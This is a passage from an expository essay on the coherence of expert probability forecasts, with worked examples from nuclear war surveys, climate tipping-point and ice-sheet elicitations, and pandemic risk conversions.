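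Nobody in Istanbul saw both versions of a question, so the results show inconsistency between groups. The evidence of individual errors comes from students. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 of them about a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer can't be right, but 58% chose it. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have produced about half of the errors.

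### What the forecasters may have meant

Critics often argue that people who seem to commit the conjunction error are giving a sensible answer to a question the experimenter didn't mean to ask. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this happens. In an earlier study, most people said that a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher, perhaps because they took "teacher" to mean a teacher of anything else. Someone could similarly read "a break in relations" as "a break without an invasion". But this reading is likely only if people see the two statements together, and the Istanbul group that judged the break alone never read about an invasion of Poland.

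Some forecasters may instead have misread the question as asking for the chance of a break *if* the Soviet Union invaded, which could reasonably be far higher than 0.47%. A minority doing so could explain the result. If three quarters of the group had answered 0.14% and the other quarter about 18%, the geometric mean would have been 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman doubt that people adopt this reading on purpose. They propose that people start from the conditional probability, because they find it easier to judge, and don't lower it enough. A conditional reading also predicts fewer errors on the heart attack questions, because another man's age has no bearing on the first man's heart, so those questions can't distinguish between the two accounts.

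The second group may also have learned something from the mention of Poland. A forecaster who had never considered an invasion might, when reminded of the possibility, decide that it was fairly likely and would probably end diplomatic relations. That forecaster would then have raised the estimate for the break alone too, if asked. If so, the error was in the first group's estimate of 0.14%, which was too low because they had not thought of an invasion. The smaller effect for oil fits this explanation well.

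Another objection, which Collins reviews in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear if the question asks for frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar. When they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. The frequency format is harder to apply to diplomacy, because a forecaster asked about a single year, such as 1983, can count cases only by imagining a hundred versions of that year.

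The Istanbul result is good evidence that describing a route to a disaster can raise the probability forecasters give. It is weaker evidence that professionals reason badly, and it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The superpowers kept their embassies open in 1983, but that was very likely whether the chance of a break in relations was 0.14% or 0.47%.

### Thirteen days, six ways to fail

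We know how the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended, but not how easily it could have ended differently. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked experts on world politics to judge this day by day.

The experts drew two curves. The first showed how likely a peaceful ending had been on each day of the crisis. They started at the end, on 29 October, when a peaceful ending was certain, and worked back to 16 October. They drew the second curve in the same way for all the more violent endings, which had a probability of zero on the final day. The two probabilities for each day should add up to 100%.

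When experts judged the violent endings as a single category, their probabilities of peace and violence added up to only slightly more than 100%. Tetlock and Lebow also had experts split the violent endings into six categories. Fighting could stay near Cuba or spread beyond the Caribbean, and in each case it could kill fewer than 100 people, kill more with conventional weapons only, or kill more and involve nuclear weapons. These six probabilities added up to much more than the single estimate, and adding the probability of peace gave totals well above 100%. Support theory predicts this pattern. The excess had to vanish on the last day because the exercise fixed the curves at 100% and 0% for that day.

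The single estimate was not necessarily the better one. People who know that a crisis ended peacefully tend to think it was always going to, and unpacking makes them consider what might have gone wrong. Experts strongly committed to one general theory of world politics were especially reluctant to admit that history could have taken another course, and imagining alternatives in detail made many experts less sure that the outcome was inevitable. But Tetlock and Lebow warn that the more effort experts put into imagining alternatives, the more they risk giving too much probability to too many of them. Each of the six endings may deserve consideration, but their probabilities and that of peace must add up to 100%.

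Tetlock found the same problem when experts forecast the future. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists and non-specialists worked through detailed scenarios about, for example, whether Quebec would secede from Canada. Businesses and governments use such exercises to make planners more open-minded. After the exercises, participants judged more of the possible futures likely, and the probabilities they assigned added up to more than 100%.

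The effect was strongest among the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. They could usually see how each scenario might come true, and raised its probability accordingly. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, could dismiss a scenario that didn't fit it. Foxes had been the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research, but the habit of mind that normally helped them also made them easier to persuade with a plausible story.

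### Imagining a nuclear war

Vividly imagining what a nuclear war would be like before estimating its probability made no significant difference to people's estimates, although the findings above might suggest that it would raise them. The psychologist Scott Plous reports this in *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1989), which draws on surveys of more than 2,000 people between 1985 and 1987. Other respondents first considered the relative likelihood of various paths to a nuclear war, and this made no significant difference either.

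Plous asked some people whether the chance of nuclear war was greater or less than 1%, and others whether it was greater or less than 90% or 99%, before asking for their own estimates. Compared with people who saw no number, those who saw the low number gave lower estimates and those who saw a high one gave higher estimates. This effect, called anchoring, made estimates inconsistent between groups even without a scenario.

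The null results conflict less with the Cuban study than they appear to. Plous's respondents considered several paths to nuclear war and then gave a single probability for it. Tetlock and Lebow collected a separate probability for each violent ending and added them up, so small overestimates could accumulate. It is also plausible that few people in the mid-1980s needed help imagining a nuclear war, whereas a Soviet invasion of Poland may have been a new idea to some of the forecasters in Istanbul. The null results are evidence against the theory that vividness alone raises probability estimates, though one set of surveys can't rule out a small effect.

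### Forecasts for a century

Experts have also given probabilities of nuclear war for several periods at once, so their forecasts can be checked directly against the nesting rule. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports forecasts from 1997 of the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The forecasts of the 11 experts on nuclear proliferation averaged 5%, 11%, 29% and 40%, and those of the other forecasters averaged 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%.

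Both sequences rise, partly because the instructions reminded forecasters that a cumulative risk can never go down. But the experts' figures imply an odd pattern. They put the risk for the first 25 years at 11%. If nobody used a nuclear weapon in that time, the implied risk was about 20% for the next 25 years and only about 15% for the 50 years after that. The risk per year would roughly double after 2022 and then fall by more than half after 2047. The rules of probability allow this, and a forecaster might believe it, but the pattern more likely arose because the form accepted only multiples of 10%, which is a crude way to record a small risk, and because the averages come from 11 people.

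### The Lugar survey

Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published a poll of 85 security experts. Richard Lugar, a US senator, chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and the poll asked about attacks with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons over the next five and ten years. (A radiological attack spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

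The experts' median probabilities of a nuclear attack over five and ten years are closely consistent. The five-year median was 10%, according to the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005), and the ten-year median was 20%, according to a review of earlier surveys in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). If the risk were the same in each five-year period, 10% for the first would give 19% for both. The 29% in the Acronym Institute's title is the ten-year mean, and comparing it with the five-year median would suggest that the experts expected the danger to grow much faster than they did.

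Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory, reproduces the ten-year averages from a 2005 paper: 29.2% for a nuclear attack, 40% for a radiological one, 32.6% for a biological one and 30.5% for a chemical one. These add up to 132%, but they can still be coherent because the kinds of attack can overlap. A coherent probability for at least one attack could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and would be about 80% if the four were independent.

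The Associated Press (2005), in *Study: World at Risk for Major Attack*, gave the combined risk as 50% over five years and up to 70% over ten. The 70% is within the permitted range but lower than 80%, perhaps because whoever calculated it expected several dangers to fall in the same decades, or because they used medians. The median for nuclear attack was nine percentage points below the mean.

The only clear contradiction comes from a secondary account of the survey rather than from the experts' answers. The Acronym Institute's summary gives 29.2% as the probability of an attack on a target "somewhere in the world", while the paper quoted by Johns Hopkins APL gives the same figure for a nuclear attack on the United States. Both could be the experts' opinion only if the experts thought no other country was at any risk.

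### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

In 2024, Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It was the largest survey of nuclear experts when it came out. The main question asked for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Neither figure conflicts with Lugar's 20%, because a nuclear attack could kill far fewer than 10 million people.

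Participants then supposed that such a catastrophe had happened, and divided 100% among its possible main causes: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, or anything else. The form made the shares add up to 100%, but partition dependence could still have pulled them towards an equal split, which is about 17% for each of the six entries. Williams and colleagues report that experts spread the risk fairly evenly over the regions. Among experts who hadn't chosen a conflict as their speciality, the median shares were 20% for Russia and NATO, 20% for Korea, 15% for India and Pakistan, and 10% for China and the United States. The experts may well have believed those numbers, but a second form with "anything else" split into several conflicts could easily have tested whether the list of options affected their answers.

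The study's questions about events before 2030 allow its best check of coherence. For each event, participants gave the probability that it would happen, the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 if it did, and the probability if it didn't. By the law of total probability, these three answers determine what the participant's overall probability of catastrophe should be.

The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and said it would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 2.3. If the overall risk is 5%, the risk with an invasion is 11.5%. Scenarios with an invasion then account for 2.9 of the 5 percentage points, so the risk without one must be about 2.8%. These numbers are reasonable. An event with probability *p* can't multiply the overall risk by more than 1/*p*, so the limit for an invasion of Taiwan is four. The study's medians for wars, nuclear detonations and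 new nuclear powers are all below their limits.

Individuals did less well. Some put the risk below their overall figure both if an event happened and if it didn't, or above it in both cases. This is impossible, because the overall figure is a weighted average of the other two. Williams and colleagues removed such answers, along with answers that contradicted the participant's written reasoning and some surprising ones that the participant hadn't explained. They removed at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 participants. The screening therefore caught at most 50 people giving contradictory probabilities, since a surprising answer can be coherent. For instance, about 15% of participants thought that an accidental nuclear explosion would lower the risk of catastrophe, and some explained that it would serve as a warning.

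Williams and colleagues removed fewer than 5% of the forecasts, and they reasonably point out that the surveys took a median of nine hours. But the removals were concentrated in the conditional questions, where 19 experts (17%) and two superforecasters (5%) made so many apparent errors that the team discarded all their conditional answers. For events that everyone judged, such as a deliberate nuclear detonation, the published effect on risk is based on fewer than 90 of the 110 experts.

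The screening was also fairly lenient. Suppose an expert puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 2% and the chance of a deliberate detonation at 10%, and says that the risk is 62% with a detonation and 1.5% without. The expert passes because one conditional answer is above 2% and the other is below it. But the weighted average of the two is about 7.6%, nearly four times the stated risk. The example is plausible, because a quarter of the experts who remained said that a deliberate detonation would multiply the risk by 31 or more, and a quarter of all experts gave such a detonation a chance of at least 10%. An event with that chance can multiply the overall risk by at most ten, so any expert in both groups was incoherent. The published quartiles don't show whether any expert was in both.

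The study also asked how much various policies would reduce the risk, and here the medians disagree with each other.

| Policy | Median expert's relative reduction | What that would take off a 5% risk | Median reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Reviews of safeguards against accidental use | 20% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All nuclear states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
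| Six policies together | 50% | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The inconsistency is only at the group level, because the two medians can come from different experts. An expert who puts the initial risk at 0.5% can't coherently predict a reduction of more than half a percentage point, however effective the policy. A reader who wants to know how much a hotline would reduce the risk could honestly quote either 1.25 or 0.85.

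The experts' median reductions for the six policies taken separately sum to 94%, against 50% for the whole package. These answers can be consistent if several policies would prevent the same wars. An ordinary conditional probability reflects both what a policy would cause and what its adoption would reveal about relations between the countries. Williams and colleagues asked participants to count only what the policy would cause, so the law of total probability doesn't apply to their answers.

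Later work has so far not changed the main figures. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) announced an October 2025 talk presenting an article based on the survey, with the same medians of 5% and 1%. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study that compares skilled forecasters with subject experts on the probability that someone uses a nuclear weapon and the probability of escalation afterwards. If the second probability is conditional on first use, an analyst can multiply the two, and the result can never exceed the probability of first use. Forecasters who judge a whole scenario at once, as in Istanbul, can rate it as more probable than one of its parts.

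## Climate tipping points and ice sheets: checking answers during the interview

Williams and colleagues removed contradictory answers from their nuclear survey after collecting them. If an interviewer notices a contradiction while the expert is still answering, the expert can fix it or explain why it isn't one. Several climate studies have worked this way. They used structured expert elicitation, which is a fixed procedure for questioning experts, giving them feedback and combining their answers. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards and argued that researchers should use such procedures more often.

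Climate researchers need expert judgment most for tipping points, thresholds beyond which a small change, such as slightly more warming, disproportionately affects part of the climate system. In *Climate tipping points and expert judgment*, Lam and Majszak (2022) explain that climate models may omit important feedbacks and that modellers tend to discard simulations in which the climate changes abruptly.

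Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) questioned 52 experts between October 2005 and April 2006 for *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. The article covers five events: a near-shutdown of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of at least half of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions. Experts judged the probability that warming would trigger each event by 2200, meaning that the change would begin or become inevitable. They could skip events outside their field, and nine declined to give any probabilities.

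The experts used a computer program to answer three questions about each event. First, they said whether triggering it was more or less probable than not triggering it. Then they rejected any verbal labels, such as "likely" or "unlikely", that didn't fit their beliefs. Finally, they gave a lower and an upper bound for the probability. The questions overlap, which makes some contradictions easy to spot. For example, an expert might say that triggering is less probable than not, but then give a range of 60% to 80%. The program checked for basic conflicts as the experts worked. Kriegler and colleagues later sent the experts the anonymous results, exchanged emails with them and let them revise their answers, without pressing them to agree.

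The article doesn't report how many answers failed the checks, so we can't use it to estimate how often climate scientists contradict themselves. Experts answered separately for low, medium and high warming. After the checks, nearly all their bounds rose with the temperature, but those of one expert on the Amazon did not. This is surprising but not incoherent, because the answers are conditional on three different scenarios, and the rules of probability don't require the danger to the forest to increase with warming.

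### Ranges that avoid sure loss

An imprecise probability is a range given in place of a single probability. Kriegler and colleagues interpret the bounds of the range as betting prices. An expert who gives an event a probability of 20% to 60% would pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and would sell such a ticket for $60 or more. At prices in between, the expert won't bet either way. Someone who knows nothing about the event can answer 0% to 100% and refuse every bet.

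A range differs from an average of several possible probabilities. An expert with a range of 20% to 60% would neither buy nor sell the ticket at $40. An expert who thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 20% or 60% should treat $40 as a fair price, just like someone who believes the probability is 40%.

The Dutch book argument also applies to ranges. Suppose an expert gives 30% to 50% for triggering the collapse of an ice sheet and 75% to 90% for not triggering it. The expert would pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the collapse is triggered, and $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if it isn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the expert spends $105 to get back $100. A set of ranges avoids sure loss if no combination of bets at its prices guarantees a loss or, equivalently, if at least one coherent set of single probabilities fits inside all the ranges. None fits here, because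 the lower bounds add up to 105%.

Ranges of 20% to 40% for triggering and 65% to 90% for not triggering avoid sure loss, because probabilities of 30% and 70% fit both. But the 40% is too high, because if not triggering has a probability of at least 65%, triggering can't have more than 35%. Peter Walley, whose theory Kriegler and colleagues used, calls ranges coherent only if every bound is as tight as the other bounds imply. An interviewer could point this out and ask the expert which bounds to change.

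Letting experts give ranges instead of exact numbers they would have to invent can prevent contradictions, but ranges can also hide contradictions. An expert whose best guesses are 30% for the melting of Greenland and 20% for the loss of at least one of the two ice sheets has broken the nesting rule. If the same expert gives ranges of 10% to 50% and 10% to 40%, the answers pass, because the ranges allow 20% for Greenland and 30% for at least one ice sheet.

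Hidden contradictions are a serious possibility in this study, because about a third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%. Any range that wide includes 50%. If an expert gives such ranges for an event and its opposite, the ranges always avoid sure loss, because both events could have a probability of 50%. The same is true of two nested events. The interview also encouraged wide ranges. Lam and Majszak report that, to reduce overconfidence, it asked experts to imagine a colleague 20 years in the future judging their work. This may well have made the answers more honest, but it also made contradictions harder to detect.

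Kriegler and colleagues also used ranges because they worried that experts might give an event some probability merely because the questionnaire mentioned it. With a range, an expert could express doubt by setting the lower bound at zero, so the article relies mainly on the lower bounds. Experts set the lower bound at zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for high warming. They might still have felt pressure to choose a number above zero, but being able to choose zero at least reduced that pressure.

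### The chance of at least one tipping point

The study's best-known result is a lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events. Kriegler and colleagues calculated it from the experts' other answers instead of asking for it.

If an expert gives one event a probability of at least 30% and another at least 20%, the probability that at least one happens could be as low as 30%, because the events may overlap completely. An analyst needs to know how much they overlap to raise this lower bound, so the questionnaire asked experts how learning that one tipping point had already been triggered would change the probability of another. Experts gave a range for the factor by which that probability would rise or fall.

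A simplified case shows how the factor helps. Take 30% for Greenland and 20% for West Antarctica as exact, and suppose that losing Greenland's ice would at most double the risk to West Antarctica. The probability of both is then at most 30% × 40%, or 12%, and the probability of at least one is at least

30% + 20% − 12% = 38%

This is eight points above the minimum without the factor, but below the 44% it would be if the events were independent. The real calculation had five events and also had to account for their order.

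To combine the experts' estimates for each event, Kriegler and colleagues then averaged the lower bounds from those with the most relevant expertise, and did the same for the upper bounds. They had no good way to tell which experts deserved more weight, so they made one calculation with equal weights and another in which each expert's weight could double or fall to zero. In the second, they chose the weights that made the lower bound for each event as low as possible.

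| Warming above the level in 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, most cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The article's abstract reports the cautious figures of 16% and 56%. The upper bounds are almost useless, since all but one are 100%.

These results were calculated from the probabilities of the single events, so they can't contradict them. But this also meant losing a chance to test the experts. If the questionnaire had asked directly for the probability of at least one event, an interviewer could have compared the answer with the calculated bound and asked about any gap. Many experts would have had trouble answering, since they had commented only on the tipping points they knew. The 16% was calculated from the group's combined answers, and perhaps no single expert believed it.

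The questions about interactions could also create contradictions that the experts didn't intend. Each expert gave one range of factors for all levels of warming. Someone who puts the risk to West Antarctica at 20% under medium warming and 60% under high warming might reasonably say that the loss of Greenland would double it. Doubling 20% gives 40%, but doubling 60% gives 120%. Kriegler and colleagues knew that the factor should depend on the warming, but asked for only one range to keep the question simple. They rightly examined how much this choice affected the results, since such a contradiction comes from the way the question was asked rather than from the expert's judgment.

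Researchers can also estimate the probability of at least one tipping point from simulations. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, published in 2024, runs a model of four interacting parts of the climate with 11,000 combinations of settings and counts the share of runs in which at least one part tips. This share is always coherent with the shares for the individual parts because they all come from the same runs, but it can still be wrong if the settings are wrong.

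### Interviews about climate sensitivity

Researchers have also interviewed climate scientists one at a time, as Granger Morgan and David Keith did for a 1995 study. CCSP (2008), a draft report from the US government's climate research programme, explains that individual interviews can record the full range of opinion, whereas people may hold back extreme views in a group. An interviewer can also point out in private that two answers conflict, without embarrassing the expert.

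The main results of such interviews concern disagreement between experts, which can occur even when each expert's judgments are coherent. Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, questioned 14 scientists. For a moderate increase in the forces that heat the planet, the scientists' median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 °C to 1.8 °C. Some experts' middle ranges, each with a 50% chance of containing the answer, did not overlap.

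The interviews also covered climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Ten of the 14 experts put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at more than 17%. Zickfeld and colleagues took 17% to be the highest chance consistent with the official range of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

There is little direct evidence that individual climate experts contradict themselves, probably in part because conflicts that experts resolve during the interview never reach the published results. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* (Millner, Calel and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to providing such evidence. In its choice experiment about climate sensitivity, some of the climate scientists made choices that no single set of probabilities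 could explain.

Suppose, for example, that a scientist would rather bet on a coin toss than on a sensitivity above 3 °C, and would also rather bet on the coin than on a sensitivity of 3 °C or less. If the scientist had a single probability for each outcome, both would have to be below 50%, even though the two must add up to 100%. But if the scientist gives each outcome a range of 30% to 70%, both choices make sense as a preference for a known probability over an uncertain one. We should call the scientist incoherent only if we think an expert must have an exact probability for everything, which seems unreasonable to require when the evidence is as ambiguous as it is for climate sensitivity.

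Interviewers can also check for consistency by asking for more information than they strictly need. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues had experts compare ranges of emissions in 2100 two at a time. If an expert considers one range twice as likely as a second, and the second three times as likely as a third, the first must be six times as likely as the third. If the expert says four times, the answers conflict. The extra comparisons take more of the expert's time, since five ranges make ten pairs.

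### Ice sheets and test questions

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked how much melting ice would raise the sea. Their median estimate for 2100 was 26 cm with 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels and 51 cm with 5 °C. They put a 5% chance on a rise of more than 81 cm with 2 °C of warming, and the same chance on more than 178 cm with 5 °C.

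The estimates come from 22 experts at two workshops in 2018, one in Washington and one near London. An ice sheet grows when snow accumulates on it and shrinks when meltwater runs off or ice flows into the sea. The experts gave a median, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile for each of these processes in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica.

Bamber and colleagues weighted the experts with the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. The experts first answered 16 test questions from their own field, in the same format, whose answers the organizers knew or could find out. In an earlier ice sheet study, for example, one question was how much ice Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in a year. Each expert then received two scores.

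The statistical accuracy score measures whether the true answers fell where the expert's percentages implied. About 14 of the 16 answers should fall inside the expert's 90% ranges, and about 8 should fall above the expert's medians. The score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's percentages were right. Scores ranged from about 0.5 for the best expert to about 0.00000001 for the worst. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can capture the true answer with a very wide range, such as zero to one kilometre.

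An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and informativeness scores, and experts below a chosen level of accuracy get no weight. Accuracy affects the weights more because it varies far more than informativeness. With the cutoff at 0.01, only eight experts received any weight, and two of them received 58% of it. A cutoff chosen to give the best score on the test questions would have left just those two. Bamber and colleagues used the lower cutoff to include more views.

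The model scores each test question separately, so it doesn't check whether an expert's answers fit together. The format guarantees a little coherence, because the parts of each answer cover every possible value and their probabilities add up to 100%. But an expert could score very well on test questions about Icelandic glaciers and then give 30% to the collapse of a particular ice sheet and 20% to the collapse of at least one.

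The published results also contain numbers that look contradictory but are not. These are the weighted group's estimates of the rise in sea level by 2300, in centimetres, in the 5 °C world:

| | Mean | Median | Level with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Antarctica | 63 | 10 | 498 |
| Greenland | 113 | 81 | 332 |
| West Antarctica | 111 | 77 | 378 |
| Sum of the three | 287 | 168 | 1,208 |
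| Published total | 287 | 202 | 966 |

The means for the three ice sheets must add up to the mean for the total, but the extreme levels need not. The sum of the three extreme levels, 1,208 cm, would have a 5% chance of being exceeded if all three ice sheets always had their worst outcomes together. If the ice sheets were independent, all three would exceed their extreme levels only about once in 8,000 cases, and the extreme level for the total would be 823 cm. The published level, 966 cm, is between these two figures because the experts expected the ice sheets to be partly linked.

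To measure those links, Bamber and colleagues asked conditional questions, such as how likely meltwater is to exceed its median if the flow of ice into the sea exceeds its median. The answers can contradict each other in ways that are hard to notice. Suppose an expert says that quantity B has a 90% chance of exceeding its median if quantity A does, and that quantity C has a 90% chance if B does. C must then have at least an 80% chance of exceeding its median if A does. An expert who instead gives C a 50% chance if A exceeds its median, perhaps because A and C seem unrelated, is incoherent.

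Nine processes make 36 pairs, and few people could keep so many answers consistent. The organizers asked about only ten pairs and three relations between ice sheets, and assumed that the rest had no further connection. Asking fewer questions reduced the chances both of a contradiction and of finding one. The links matter for planning because analysts who ignore them can underestimate extreme outcomes, as *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024) shows using the same case. Bamber and colleagues report that including the links raised the estimates by about 15%.

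The workshops revealed two serious misunderstandings. One expert had interpreted the three processes differently from the questionnaire, and another had misread the baseline. Both experts' answers may have been coherent for the questions they thought they were answering. Although everyone was in one room, the organizers had no time to go back over the baseline with the second expert, so they left out the affected answers, which a short conversation might have saved.

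### SHELF and IDEA

Two other widely used procedures rely more on discussion. In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), experts write down their own judgments about an uncertain quantity and then compare them with a facilitator's help. The group then agrees on one probability distribution, which should represent what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts give private estimates, see everyone's answers without names, discuss the differences and the meaning of the question, and then give new private estimates, which the organizers average.

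SHELF makes the group's beliefs about any one quantity coherent, because the group expresses them as a probability distribution, which is always coherent. The facilitator can ask whether the group accepts what the distribution implies, such as a 20% chance of a rise of more than two metres. But a group that agrees on one distribution for Greenland and another for all the ice sheets together could still contradict itself, unless the facilitator compares the two. In IDEA, the discussion can reveal that two people have understood a question differently, which would have helped with the misread baseline. But its basic steps don't compare an expert's answers to different questions, so incoherent answers can go unnoticed in both rounds.

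The procedures also differ in how they combine the experts' judgments. SHELF asks the group to agree, while the classical model and IDEA use a formula, and the choice of formula matters. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that the sea will rise by 0 to 10 cm and another is 90% sure that it will rise by 90 to 100 cm. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 45 to 55 cm, which both consider very unlikely. Bamber and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities the experts gave to each possible rise, which in this example would keep both ranges in the result.

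An organizer could add a coherence check to any of these procedures with little extra work. After an expert has answered questions about each ice sheet and the links between them, a computer can calculate the total those answers imply. The interviewer can also ask for the total directly and show the expert both figures. If they conflict, the expert can decide which answer to change, and may have a good reason for the choice that a formula for correcting the numbers afterwards could not take into account.

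## Pandemics: yearly risk, long-run risk and conditional forecasts

Pandemic forecasts often cover different periods. If one expert gives the risk per year and another gives the risk by 2100, we have to convert one of the figures before we can tell whether they agree. An interviewer can compare an expert's figures for three ice sheets with a figure for the total without this step, because they all refer to the same date.

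The conversion starts from the chance of escaping. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year without a pandemic is 99%, and the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The rest is the cumulative risk. For a yearly risk of *p*, that gives

P(at least one in *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A steady 1% yearly risk of a pandemic compounds to about 52% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. An expert who puts the chance of a pandemic by 2100 at 2% implies a yearly risk of only about 0.03%.

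| Steady yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 52% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 78% |

For small risks, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years closely approximates the long-run risk. For larger risks the result is too high, and a risk of 2% a year, for example, would come to 148% by 2100. This happens because multiplication gives the expected number of years with a pandemic, so a century with three such years counts three times.

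*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) miscalculates a long-run pandemic risk. It lists several pandemic forecasts, including a yearly risk of about 2% for a pandemic like COVID-19, and gives 66.8% as the chance of one within 20 years. But 66.8% is the chance of having none, so the chance of at least one is 33.2%. The error has little effect on the paper's argument, which relies on the yearly rates. Converting the listed forecasts to yearly rates also shows that some agree more closely than they seem to. For example, a 2008 survey on the list put the chance of a natural pandemic killing over a million people by 2100 at 60%, which is almost exactly 1% a year.

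### When the yearly risk changes

The formula assumes that every year carries the same risk. If the risk changes, we multiply together each year's own chance of escape, and an expert can coherently give any sequence of cumulative probabilities that never falls. We can still work out what a sequence implies about the years between two dates, and ask whether the expert has a reason to believe it:

Risk between the dates, if nothing happens before = (later total − earlier total) / (1 − earlier total)

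*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) converts median forecasts from a 2022 tournament in this way. The experts' figures for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% for the rest of the century. This pattern could be reasonable if biotechnology first makes attacks easier and defences later catch up. But their figures for natural pathogens also peak between 2030 and 2050 and then fall by two thirds. Better medicine might explain the fall, but it's harder to see why natural outbreaks should first become more dangerous.

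Uncertainty can also make the implied yearly risk fall, even if the true risk never changes. Suppose an expert thinks the yearly risk is either zero or 2%, with equal probability. The risk for next year is then 1%. The risk by 2100 is half of 78%, or 39%, which is well below the 52% the formula gives for a steady 1%. Each year without the event makes it more likely that the risk is zero, so the expert's yearly figure should fall. An expert whose long-run probability looks too low for the yearly one may therefore have made no mistake.

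### Longer periods, similar answers

Some forecasters barely adjust for the length of the period. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment in which one group of forecasters judged the chance that the Assad regime in Syria would fall within three months, and another group judged the chance that it would fall within six. Regular forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

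At a steady rate, 15% over three months becomes 28% over six, so the superforecasters came fairly close. The regular forecasters' 40% would become 64%, but they answered 41%. Even if we treat their answers as one person's, they don't break any rule of probability. But they imply that the regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months and, if it survived, less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Few people could have had a reason to believe that. We can't tell from the experiment which answer was further off, since someone who believed 41% for six months should have said about 23% for three.

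People seem to adjust their probabilities more for the length of the period when they answer for several periods side by side. The study that produced the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war also asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged possible changes to national borders. On average, the probabilities rose by 4 percentage points from the 5-year to the 10-year forecasts and by another 8 from the 10-year to the 25-year forecasts.

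Tetlock and colleagues used each five-year forecast to calculate what the two longer-period forecasts should be if the yearly risk stayed constant. The actual forecasts differed from the calculated ones by 8 percentage points on average. Adding up the five-year risks gave a worse match, with a difference of 10 percentage points. People who gave at least 10% for five years mostly gave forecasts that were too low for the longer periods, which Tetlock and colleagues suggest may come from anchoring on the five-year answer.

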